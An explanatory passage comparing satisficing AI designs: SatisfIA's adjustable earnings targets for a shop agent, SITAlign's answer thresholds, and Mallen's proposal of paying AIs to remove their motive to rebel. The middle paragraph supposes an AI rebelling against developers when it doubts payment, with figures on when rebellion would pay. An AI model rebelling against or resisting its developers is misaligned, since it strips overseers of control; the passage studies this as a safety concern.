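An agent built like SatisfIA's would not chase its losses. Suppose the shop agent should earn $2,000 in a month and expects $1,000 in each half, but bad luck leaves it with only $600 from the first half. A gambler, or an agent that subtracts its earnings from the target, would now aim for $1,400. SatisfIA's rule sets the new target by its relative position among the results still achievable. If the bad luck has not changed the prospects for the second half, the target for that half stays at $1,000 and the agent accepts the shortfall. But if $2,000 was out of reach from the start, the guarantee no longer applies, and moving the target to the nearest achievable value would turn the agent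 into a maximizer.

SITAlign has no way to stop when it can't meet a threshold. It gives the unmet criterion more weight and keeps writing, so a user may receive a substandard answer without warning. Under Mallen's proposal, an AI that isn't paid, or doesn't believe it will be, regains its motive to rebel. If its trust in the developers falls from 100 to 50 percent, the chance of success that would justify a rebellion falls from 99 to about 50 percent.

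An exact target can make an agent wasteful when its normal plan would exceed the target. Suppose the shop's normal plan would earn $2,600 on average and a reduced plan would earn $1,700. To average $2,000, the agent has to follow the reduced plan two thirds of the time, perhaps by turning customers away, which few owners would want. A range of acceptable results, say from $2,000 to $3,000, avoids this waste and still rules out unlimited growth.

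If an answer is more harmless than the threshold requires, SITAlign gives harmlessness no weight and lets it fall towards the threshold whenever that makes the answer more helpful. A satisfied AI of the kind Mallen hopes for would instead act on its other motives, so the outcome would depend on whether those motives are helpful.

Human targets often rise after success, but SatisfIA's target and SITAlign's thresholds do not, because people set them as inputs. A SITAlign user can change a threshold between answers without retraining, which also makes the threshold easy to remove. Under Mallen's proposal, the level at which an AI is satisfied is harder to control because it is stored in the model's parameters, and any later training may change it. He recommends that developers repeat the measurement periodically, especially after training.
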